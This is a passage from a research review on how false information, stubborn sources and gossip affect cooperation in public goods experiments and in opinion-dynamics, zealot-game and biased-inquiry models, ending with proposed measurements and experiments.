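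These players lied much less about the return than van den Berg's players lied about their own contributions. One possible reason is that a lie about the return can make others waste their money on a worthless project, while a lie about one's own contribution mainly hides selfishness. The games differed in too many other ways to test this explanation. Players were also substantially less truthful when the experimenters had them plan a message for each possible hint in advance.

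### When doubts about the return become doubts about people

Players could not prove that someone had lied about her hint, but her behaviour could look suspicious. Cox and Stoddard counted a player as suspicious if she said "high", at least one of the others did not contradict her, and she then kept her token. After seeing someone do this, players were less likely to contribute, even when most of their information was favourable. Their odds of contributing were 77 percent lower in the original game and 68 percent lower with the narrower range of returns. With less reliable hints, the drop was smaller and not significant.

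Cox and Stoddard suggest that players suspected a lie. But the player they suspected had also failed to contribute, and conditional cooperators would respond to that even if they believed her message. A false message about the return can therefore damage cooperation by misleading people about what their money will achieve, and later by making them less willing to cooperate with the sender.

Lying becomes much more common when people stand to gain from a bad decision. In Mukherjee and Rentschler's *Social Media, Misinformation, and Voting Decisions*, groups of five voted between two policies. One policy gave every member a payment, but each member also had a private payment that depended on which policy won. Members could buy information about which policy was best for everyone and post it on a simple social media platform.

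When the platform allowed only truthful posts, groups chose the better policy more often than groups without a platform. When it allowed false posts, 47 percent of posts were misleading, and groups made worse decisions than those without a platform. People still bought more information than they did without a platform, but they followed an average of 3.35 members, compared with 3.75 when posts had to be truthful. Mukherjee and Rentschler identify this drop in following as the main reason for the worse decisions. Their participants voted and did not contribute to a common pot, so the result shows that lies can worsen a group's choice of policy but doesn't show whether they make people less generous.

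### Asking for more than the group needs

An authority may also exaggerate how much a group has to contribute. A manager might ask for more overtime than a job requires, in case some people don't do their share. In *Facing Inflated Rules*, Grund and Monschau (2025) tested 220 people, nearly all students, to see whether this works.

Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each member had 10 tokens per round. If their contributions reached a threshold of 20 or 22 tokens, depending on the group, everyone received a bonus worth half the threshold. Contributions above the threshold were wasted, and if the group fell short, its members lost their contributions. Before the second ten rounds, most groups received a rule specifying how much each member should give. The amounts in some rules added up to exactly the threshold, while those in inflated rules added up to two tokens more.

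| Result in the last ten rounds | Exact rule | Inflated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the threshold | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Hit the threshold exactly | 85.5% | 35.0% |
| Went over the threshold | 8.1% | 58.2% |

The inflated rules wasted tokens without making groups any more likely to succeed, and people were about 18 percentage points less likely to follow them. Suppose the threshold is 20 and under the rule two members give 5 tokens each and the other two give 6, for a total of 22. If everyone else follows the rule, one member can keep back 2 tokens and still get the bonus. If two members do this, the group falls short and no one gets the bonus.

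Success rates were already above 93 percent, so even a useful safety margin could hardly have raised them. Participants also knew the true threshold, so the rule was too demanding but did not mislead them. If they had falsely believed the threshold was 22, they would have seen no spare tokens to save. Such a lie might, as inflated feedback did, increase obedience until somebody exposed it, but Grund and Monschau's experiment cannot show whether it would.

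### Believing what suits one's side

A false claim about the value of contributing can change behaviour by changing what people believe, and people accept some claims more easily than others. Political partisans, for example, often believe claims that favour their own side, perhaps because they want those claims to be true or because they have heard different facts.

To separate these explanations, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, created new loyalties. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that appeared to place them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers actually assigned the teams at random, so neither team had any reason to know more than the other about either country. Participants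 then judged whether statements were true, including one that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

The researchers measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones and, separately, how readily they accepted statements whether true or false. Across two experiments with 1,411 American adults, people more readily accepted statements that favoured their team, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge. Giving everyone the same facts may therefore not be enough to make them agree.

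The experiments measured belief rather than cooperation, and participants did not have to give anything up. A weak team identity might change what people accept as true without changing how much they contribute. In Dimant's experiment, for example, a shared taste in painters had no effect on contributions. Real political identities are stronger, but they also come with hostility towards opponents and differences in knowledge, so the effects of all three are harder to separate.

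### Real claims about climate and health

False claims about real public goods, such as a stable climate or protection from disease, can change people's beliefs, intentions and actions, but a claim that changes beliefs does not necessarily change actions.

Two experiments in *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) tested how climate misinformation affects beliefs. In the first, all participants read an accurate message about the scientific consensus, and some then read misinformation. The misinformation lowered their average estimate of the scientific consensus from about 90 percent to 83 percent and slightly weakened their belief that climate change is happening. It had no significant effect on belief that humans cause climate change, on worry or on support for action. Support was slightly lower after misinformation (p = 0.09), and with only about 200 participants, the experiment may have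 missed a small effect. In the second experiment, misinformation also significantly reduced perceived consensus and belief that climate change is happening.

The average effect of misinformation on intentions is also small, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association. It describes a randomised trial in Britain and the United States in which people read five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The share who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated fell slightly in both countries. In another experiment, false information about COVID-19 slightly reduced intentions to get vaccinated but did not affect other intentions.

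*Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation* (Larzabal‐Fernandez, Castrechini Trotta and Vázquez, 2025) compared messages denying the scientific consensus on climate change with accurate or neutral ones, testing 673 people in Spain and 365 in Ecuador. The effect on intentions to protect the environment depended on gender and political orientation, so an average can hide differences between people. But stating an intention requires no sacrifice, so people who say they will do less may not behave any differently.

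In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) measured whether participants would give up time and effort to benefit the environment. After answering questions about their climate beliefs, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations of digits. An environmental organisation planted a real tree for each page they completed with more than 90 percent accuracy.

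The researchers randomly assigned 6,816 people to eight groups. One group read 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation and rated their feelings about climate action after each one. Another group read no tweets. The next table shows how much these two groups differed, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary).

| Outcome | Effect of reading the tweets |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings about climate action | −0.33 |
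| Belief that climate change is real | −0.19 |
| Belief that humans cause it | −0.12 |
| Belief that its consequences are bad | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Ability to tell true climate statements from false ones | −0.14 |
| Pages completed for trees | −0.24 |

People who read the tweets completed about 0.6 fewer pages on average (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.80). This drop is substantial, because participants across the whole study planted only about 1.6 trees each.

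However, the tweets may not have reduced effort by persuading people. The comparison group had not read and rated 20 statements, so it may have been less tired or bored when the task began. The effect on effort was also larger than any of the effects on belief, which suggests that something other than belief contributed, possibly fatigue or the more negative feelings the tweets produced. Giving the comparison group 20 neutral tweets to read and rate would help separate these explanations.

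The study also cannot show which kind of claim reduced people's effort. Many tweets said that climate policies were expensive or useless, which concerns the value of contributing. Others made people look selfish or unhelpful. One described elites eating gourmet meat at a climate summit while telling everyone else to eat insects, and another said that China was responsible for most of a rise in global emissions. Readers might have made less effort because it seemed pointless, or because other people did not seem to be doing their part.

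Spampatti and colleagues gave each of the six remaining groups a different short text to read before the tweets, to help them resist disinformation. The texts stressed the scientific consensus, the trustworthiness of climate scientists, the costs and benefits of climate action, moral duty, the accuracy of information or the pleasure of helping the environment. None of them significantly protected people's beliefs about climate change or the number of pages they completed. The text about accuracy helped people tell true statements from false ones, but it did not lead them to do more to plant trees.

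## What the experiments imply for models of stubborn and misleading sources

Most cooperation experiments involve small groups and last an hour or two. To study how a stubborn or misleading source might affect thousands of people over a long time, researchers build mathematical models in which simulated people follow a fixed rule for responding to what they see. The results depend heavily on that rule. Under some common rules, a single stubborn person eventually gains complete control of a group, but people in experiments respond too weakly to what they see for that to happen.

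### Copying and averaging

In the voter model, each person holds one of two opinions and repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour. If one person never changes her opinion, the whole population eventually adopts it, whatever the others thought at first, as *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) describes. The others may come close to agreeing against her, but someone can always copy her, and her opinion can then spread again. Once everyone agrees with her, there is nobody left to copy the other opinion from. If both opinions have stubborn supporters, the group never fully agrees.

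A few stubborn people can have this effect even in a very large population. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, found that how far opinion swings depends on the number of zealots, not on their share of the population. Position also matters, since on a grid two opposing zealots next to each other largely cancel out, and the rest of the group tends towards agreement. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) adds that above a critical number of zealots, most other people support whichever opinion has more zealots.

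Other models treat an opinion as a number that people adjust gradually. In the version that Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, studied, a person's next opinion is

(sum of neighbours' opinions + K × own initial opinion) / (number of neighbours + K),

where K measures her stubbornness. If K is zero for everyone, people in most networks come to agree on an average that gives more weight to those with more connections. If just one person has a K above zero, everyone ends up with her initial opinion, even if she is only slightly stubborn. The others keep averaging, so their own starting opinions fade away, while hers re-enters the average every round.

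When several people are stubborn, everyone else settles on a mixture of the stubborn people's opinions. For example, if five people stand in a line and the two at the ends always hold opinions of 0 and 1, the three between them settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) treats the voter model, in which one person fully adopts the other's opinion whenever two people meet, as a special case of a similar process.

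A stubborn person can take a long time to bring everyone else to her opinion. If 100 people all observe one another and one of them never changes her opinion, the gap between her and the others shrinks by about 1 percent per round. After ten rounds, a common length for an experiment, the others have moved only about a tenth of the way towards her. A short experiment could therefore miss a large eventual effect, which is one reason to use a model.

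### Games with zealots

In models of opinion, people lose nothing by changing their minds. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, Masuda (2012) had simulated people play a prisoner's dilemma, so they could earn less by changing their choice. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, which is more than 1, and everyone else earns nothing. Zealots always cooperate, while the other players occasionally copy the choice of someone in the population and are more likely to copy people who earn more.

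Let y be the number of zealots per ordinary player, and let v, between 0 and 1, be the weight of earnings in deciding whom people copy. Masuda showed that everyone eventually cooperates if

T ≤ 1 + y/v.

With one zealot for every ten ordinary players and T = 1.5, everyone ends up cooperating if v is 0.1. Masuda's formula gives a cooperation rate among ordinary players of about 73 percent if v is 1/3, and 20 percent if v is 1. The zealots therefore have the most influence when people pay little attention to others' earnings in choosing whom to imitate. Masuda cites evidence that people do this to some extent, from an experiment in which players failed to copy the most successful person about 30 percent of the time.

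*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) reports a similar result for another common rule, under which people are more likely to copy someone who earns more but sometimes copy someone who earns less. Under this rule, zealots always produce at least some cooperation, because defectors occasionally copy them.

The experiments by Shen and colleagues allow a rough check of Masuda's equation. In one session, three-quarters of opponents were undisclosed zealots. Under Masuda's equation, every ordinary player would eventually cooperate with that many zealots and the experiment's payoffs, even if earnings have their full weight. The students cooperated about 21 percent of the time. They played too few rounds to show what would happen in the long run, but even those who met only undisclosed zealots cooperated in less than a third of rounds, far less than people who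 simply copied what they saw would have.

A stubborn agent can also change behaviour without setting an example. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) simulates bots that do not play the game but add to or subtract from the earnings of everyone near them. When everyone interacts with everyone, the bots affect cooperators and defectors equally and do not help cooperation. On a grid, cooperators cluster together, so bots that take money away can hurt mainly defectors. Cooperation then spreads, but total earnings fall as the number of bots increases. A modeller studying information has to separate its effects from these effects on earnings.

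### Inquiry with a biased source

A third family of models concerns people trying to find out whether something works, such as a new medical treatment. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner added one permanently biased member to a community of honest researchers and concluded that the community could never settle on the truth. One of their solutions was to let researchers choose whom to trust.

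Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, studied a source that never reports a false result. They based it on the American tobacco industry, which publicised genuine studies that happened to favour smoking. In their model, researchers compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly better. Policy makers do no research but read results from some of the researchers and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that make the new treatment look worse.

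The propagandist can find many misleading results among small studies. Suppose the new treatment works 55 percent of the time. About 26 percent of studies with ten patients will then find that it works less than half the time. That share falls to about 13 percent for studies with 100 patients and below 0.1 percent for studies with 1,000.

Suppose a policy maker knows that the new treatment works either 55 or 45 percent of the time, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the higher figure is right. A ten-patient study with six successes raises this chance to 33 percent, and one with four successes brings it back to 25. If the propagandist then sends her the second study again and she counts it as new evidence, the chance drops to 18 percent. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without such double counting, in which the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead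 policy makers.

In many of the simulations, the researchers became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Policy makers did better when they consulted more researchers. But if the number they consulted stayed fixed, they often did worse as the research community grew, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate could also help the propagandist by allowing more time to spread misleading results.

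A propagandist with a research budget can mislead even more effectively by running tiny studies. With enough money for 1,000 patients, she could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. One study with all 1,000 patients would almost certainly reveal the truth. Weatherall and colleagues found that even a well-meaning journalist can mislead policy makers by always reporting one result from each side, which slows their acceptance of the better treatment.

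These policy makers update their beliefs correctly on each result but ignore how it reached them. That is a reasonable description of people who do not suspect selection, such as the players who saw only the highest or lowest contribution in their group without knowing why, but a poor one of the players who knew the selection rule. A policy maker who knew the propagandist's rule and could already see all the original studies would learn nothing from the propagandist's selection.

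Some models do include suspicion. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes one by Erik Olsson and colleagues in which people revise their opinion of a source's reliability along with their belief in its claim. In the model in *Scientific Polarization* (2017), researchers treat one another's evidence as uncertain. These models are closer to the gossip experiments, where senders discounted their rivals' messages. But a realistic model should also allow for misplaced suspicion, like the distrust senders in Queensland seem to have shown their team-mates.

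### How much influence one stubborn source can have

A simple example shows how the response slope limits a stubborn source. It is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. Suppose one member of a group of five always sends the same signal, and the other four respond to the average they see. Each of the four sees three responsive players and the stubborn one. If the responsive players all contribute x, then

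x = a + b[(1 − w)x + ws],

where s is the stubborn player's signal, w is its weight in the average (here 1/4), b is the response slope and a is what a player would give after seeing an average of zero. Solving for x gives

x = (a + bws) / (1 − b(1 − w)).

If s rises by one unit, each player at first gives bw more. The players then see one another giving more and respond to that too, so the final increase is bw / (1 − b(1 − w)).

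The next table uses the two slopes that van den Berg and colleagues measured, with and without the possibility of lying, and compares them with pure copying.

| Response slope | Immediate effect of one unit | Final effect of one unit | Final drop in contributions if the signal falls from 20 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 5.5 |
| 1 (pure copying) | 0.25 | 1 | 20 |

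With a slope of 1, which is pure copying, the stubborn player eventually has complete influence. The difference from a slope of 0.60 is larger in bigger groups, where the stubborn player has less weight. If that weight is 1/20, the final effect is 0.07 with a slope of 0.60 but still 1 with a slope of 1.

Ghaderi and Srikant's formula gives the same results if the responsive players are partly stubborn. With four others to observe, a slope of 0.60 corresponds to a stubbornness K of about 2.7, and a slope of 0.27 to a K of about 10.8. The measurements are therefore compatible with opinion averaging, but not with the assumption that everyone except the stubborn source has a K of zero. If every player keeps giving some weight to her own starting point, no single source can draw the whole group to its position.

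The example leaves out several things that could change the size of the effect. Its contributions settle at one level, whereas in most public goods games they fall gradually over many rounds, partly because players' beliefs change slowly. On Fischbacher and Gächter's average line, contributions without a stubborn source would settle at about 1.7 units. If players responded immediately to the last round's average, contributions would close more than half of the remaining gap to that level each round. With the gradual changes in beliefs that Fischbacher and Gächter measured, they would close only about a quarter of it.

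Because players learn gradually, a source also has more influence if it repeats itself. On the same estimates, if the others give one unit more in a single round, a player gives about 0.18 more in the next. If they keep giving one unit more for many rounds, her contribution rises by about 0.42. For a stubborn source with a weight of 1/4, the first slope implies a final effect of 0.05 and the second 0.15. A slope measured from one round to the next can therefore understate the source's influence over time. That influence is still incomplete as long as the long-run slope is below 1.

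Differences in slope between people matter when people with similar slopes are grouped together. Suppose half of a population copies others exactly and half ignores them. If the two kinds are evenly mixed and everyone sees the same average, in which a stubborn source has a quarter of the weight, the source's final effect on average contributions is 0.2. If they live in separate groups, each with its own stubborn source, one group follows its source completely and the other not at all, so the average effect is 0.5, even though the average slope is the same.

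Finally, slopes change with suspicion. When the slope drops from 0.60 to 0.27, the source's final influence falls by more than two-thirds. But contributions can still fall, because suspicion can also reduce a, the amount people give regardless of the signal. Players who suspect a source may ignore its message and still give less because they no longer trust the group. The formula also assumes that the responsive players report their own contributions truthfully, but many of van den Berg's players did not.

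### False information about where cooperators are

*Impact of misinformation in the evolution of collective cooperation on networks* (Meng, Broom and Li, 2023) models players who occupy some of the sites on a grid and play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. A player may move to a nearby empty site if she expects to earn more there, and then copies her highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more than she does. In one area, every defector looks like a cooperator to anyone considering a move. Once a player has moved, she sees her neighbours' real choices.

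This misinformation usually reduced cooperation, but slightly increased it when the reward for defecting was small. The dividing line depends on whether a cluster of cooperators can survive next to a defector. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0.1 each, and a defector earns T from a cooperator. If each site has k neighbours, a defector with k − 1 cooperating neighbours earns (k − 1)T + 0.1, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns k. The cooperator earns more if

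T < (k − 0.1) / (k − 1).

This threshold is 1.45 with three neighbours, 1.3 with four and 1.18 with six. Below it, the false information draws defectors away from the edges of cooperative clusters. They arrive at places that looked full of cooperators, find defectors, move on and eventually settle next to successful cooperators, whom they copy. Above it, players keep moving towards places that only look attractive, and stable clusters never form.

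Meng and colleagues also tried the opposite distortion, in which cooperators look like defectors, and cooperation fell further. This fits the experiments in which groups saw only their lowest contribution, though the reasons differ. Pessimistic players gave less in those experiments, whereas players in the simulation avoid places where they could have joined other cooperators.

The harm from flattering information in strong dilemmas need not contradict the Hamburg experiment, in which inflated feedback sustained contributions, because the false information affected different decisions. The Hamburg players could not leave their groups, and the false figures influenced how much they gave. Meng's players always see the truth when they decide whether to cooperate, and the lie affects only where they go. Meng and colleagues say that the effect of misinformation depends on how one models it.

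The model's least realistic assumption is that players never learn. They can move to a misleading area again and again, find defectors each time and still believe the next report. People in the gossip experiments became better at judging messages once they had played with the receiver. If simulated players learned this way, they might stop moving, which would remove much of the harm in strong dilemmas and the small benefit in weak ones. An experimenter could test the model by letting people choose between groups based on inflated ratings and varying how much they gain by defecting.

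### Gossip that nobody doubts

In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022), Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma simulated people who meet in pairs, choose whether to cooperate and then gossip about their previous partner. They compared gossipers who always tell the truth, gossipers who always say that their previous partner defected, and gossipers who report defections truthfully but say nothing about cooperation.

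The researchers compared groups that gossiped with a group whose members relied only on their own experience. When partners met at random and cooperated more with people who had a good reputation, truthful gossip made no significant difference to cooperation, but the other two kinds strongly reduced it. Everyone started with about a 50 percent chance of cooperating, so truthful gossipers spread good and bad news equally often and the effects cancelled out, while the other gossipers spread only bad news.

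Testori and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people never judge whether gossip is reliable. This matters most for the gossiper who always says "defected". She is a stubborn source, and anyone who noticed that her reports don't depend on what happened would ignore her. The gossiper who reports only defections is more useful to an attentive listener, who could take her silence as a sign that the partner had cooperated.

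People in experiments fall somewhere between these attentive listeners and the simulated ones. In the Queensland groups with competition, a rival's message had only about a third as much effect on how much senders passed on as a message had in groups without competition. A simulation in which listeners discounted messages this much would probably show less damage. But donors in Sommerfeld's experiment followed comments that gave them no new information, so it would also be wrong to assume that people ignore every worthless source.

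### Gossip that creates agreement

Gossip can also affect cooperation by making people agree about who deserves help. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is selfish. An observer who shares her opinion may approve, but one who thinks well of Bob may decide that Ann is selfish. When opinions differ, people can lose their good reputations for refusals they consider justified.

Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip a population needs to avoid this problem. Their simulated people first form their own judgements. They then either adopt the opinions of randomly chosen peers or, with a certain probability, that of a single source that everyone can consult. Any given amount of peer gossip is mathematically equivalent to some probability of consulting the source.

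For example, suppose 80 percent of observers, judging independently, would consider a person good. Two observers would then agree 68 percent of the time. If each has a 50 percent chance of adopting the source's opinion instead of their own, they agree 76 percent of the time. The gain is only 8 percentage points because the source guarantees agreement only when both observers adopt its opinion, which happens a quarter of the time.

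Discounting therefore weakens this effect of gossip disproportionately. If people reject half of what the source tells them, the chance that both adopt its opinion falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent, and the gain in agreement falls from 8 points to 2. Kawakatsu's simulated people never reject an opinion like this, so the amount of gossip that sustains cooperation in the model may not be enough for people who do.

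Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip can help or harm cooperation, depending on whether the bias is favourable or unfavourable and how strong it is. The gossip experiments suggest that it also matters whom the gossip is about. A favourable lie may exaggerate a cooperator's generosity or cover up for a defector, and these had opposite effects in Peters and Fonseca's experiment. A model with a single bias towards good or bad news cannot distinguish these two kinds of lie. It would need separate error rates for reports about cooperators and defectors.

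### Fitting a model and testing it on new games

A model can fit the data used to build it and still fail elsewhere. A stronger test is to estimate people's responses in one setting, then use those estimates unchanged to predict what happens in another.

Stewart and colleagues used maximum likelihood to estimate the probabilities that players in the voter game would stick with their own party, choosing the values that best accounted for the choices in games with evenly split polls. They then used the same values to simulate the four other kinds of network. According to the estimates, some people always voted for their own party, so the games included human zealots as well as the artificial ones the experimenters had planted.

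The predictions came close to the results, but some were too broad to be a strong test of the model. For games with one better-placed party, the 95 percent range for the share of games with a winner was 20 to 70 percent, so many other results would also have fit. The predictions for vote shares were more precise. With one-sided bots, the model predicted a vote share of 54 to 59 percent for the bots' party. The observed average was 53 percent, which suggests that the model slightly overstates the bots' effect.

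All four tests also used the same payoffs, party sizes and playing time as the original games. The tests show that people's responses carried over to new networks, but not that those responses would carry over to false polls or to players who know their polls are skewed.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions across a much wider range of games. The researchers varied 14 features at once, including group size, the return on contributions, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. In total, 7,100 people played under 360 different conditions, half with punishment and half without. The researchers fitted several statistical models to the first 320 conditions and used them to predict the effect of punishment in the other 40, which they ran 8 to 12 times each.

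Relative to always guessing the earlier average, the best model explained 53 percent of the variation in the efficiency of the new groups with punishment. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2 percent, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5 percent. No individual forecaster did better than the model. However, the test included only 20 new games with punishment, and the confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics just included zero.

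Punishment raised contributions on average, but its effect on group earnings ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain. The most useful feature for predicting the result was whether players could talk. Several other features mattered mainly in combination. For instance, longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. An experiment that varied one feature at a time would have missed this interaction.

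Alsobay and colleagues did not give players false information, so their model cannot predict the effect of a misleading source. But researchers could use the same method to vary the accuracy of reports, the share of stubborn players, what players know about the source and whether they can punish one another. The separate experiments on these features used different games and participants, so it is hard to tell how the features interact. Ter Meer found that false reports did much more harm in groups with punishment, which suggests that they do interact.

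### What a modeller should measure

Each kind of model depends on a different response, and the existing experiments measured some of these responses better than others.

| Kind of model | Response the modeller has to specify | Measurement that would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging and copying | How far people move towards a signal that never changes | The response slope after many rounds of the same signal |
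| Games with zealots | How much earnings affect whom people copy | Choices when players can see both what others did and what they earned |
| Inquiry with a biased source | Whether people allow for the way a source selects its results | Beliefs before and after they learn the selection rule |
| Gossip | How often people adopt another person's opinion | Responses to honest and dishonest gossipers, estimated separately |

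For public goods games, a modeller should measure the slope and the level of contributions separately for low and high signals, because a single straight line would hide differences between the two. Lauer's players reacted more strongly to an average below their own contribution than to one above it. A stubborn free rider may therefore lower contributions by more than an equally visible stubborn cooperator raises them.

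Beliefs and contributions also need to be measured separately. If people stop believing a source, a correction will change little, because the false figure no longer influences them. If they believe it but respond weakly, a correction could still change their expectations, and therefore whom they punish or trust. Models of gossip need data on the people the messages describe as well as on the readers, because a model of readers' responses alone would miss the extra returns that even misdirected gossip produced in Exeter.

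One useful experiment would place a single stubborn player in groups of five and show everyone the average contribution of the other four. In some groups she would always give 20 units, and in others she would switch from 20 to nothing halfway through. The experimenters could estimate how the other players respond when they do not know about her, then predict the results for larger groups and for groups that do know. If people copied the average exactly, the switch would lower the others' contributions by about 19 units within ten rounds. With a slope of 0.60, the drop would be about 5.5 units, and with a slope of 0.27, about 1.7. A small experiment could rule out exact copying, but distinguishing between the two measured slopes would take many more groups.
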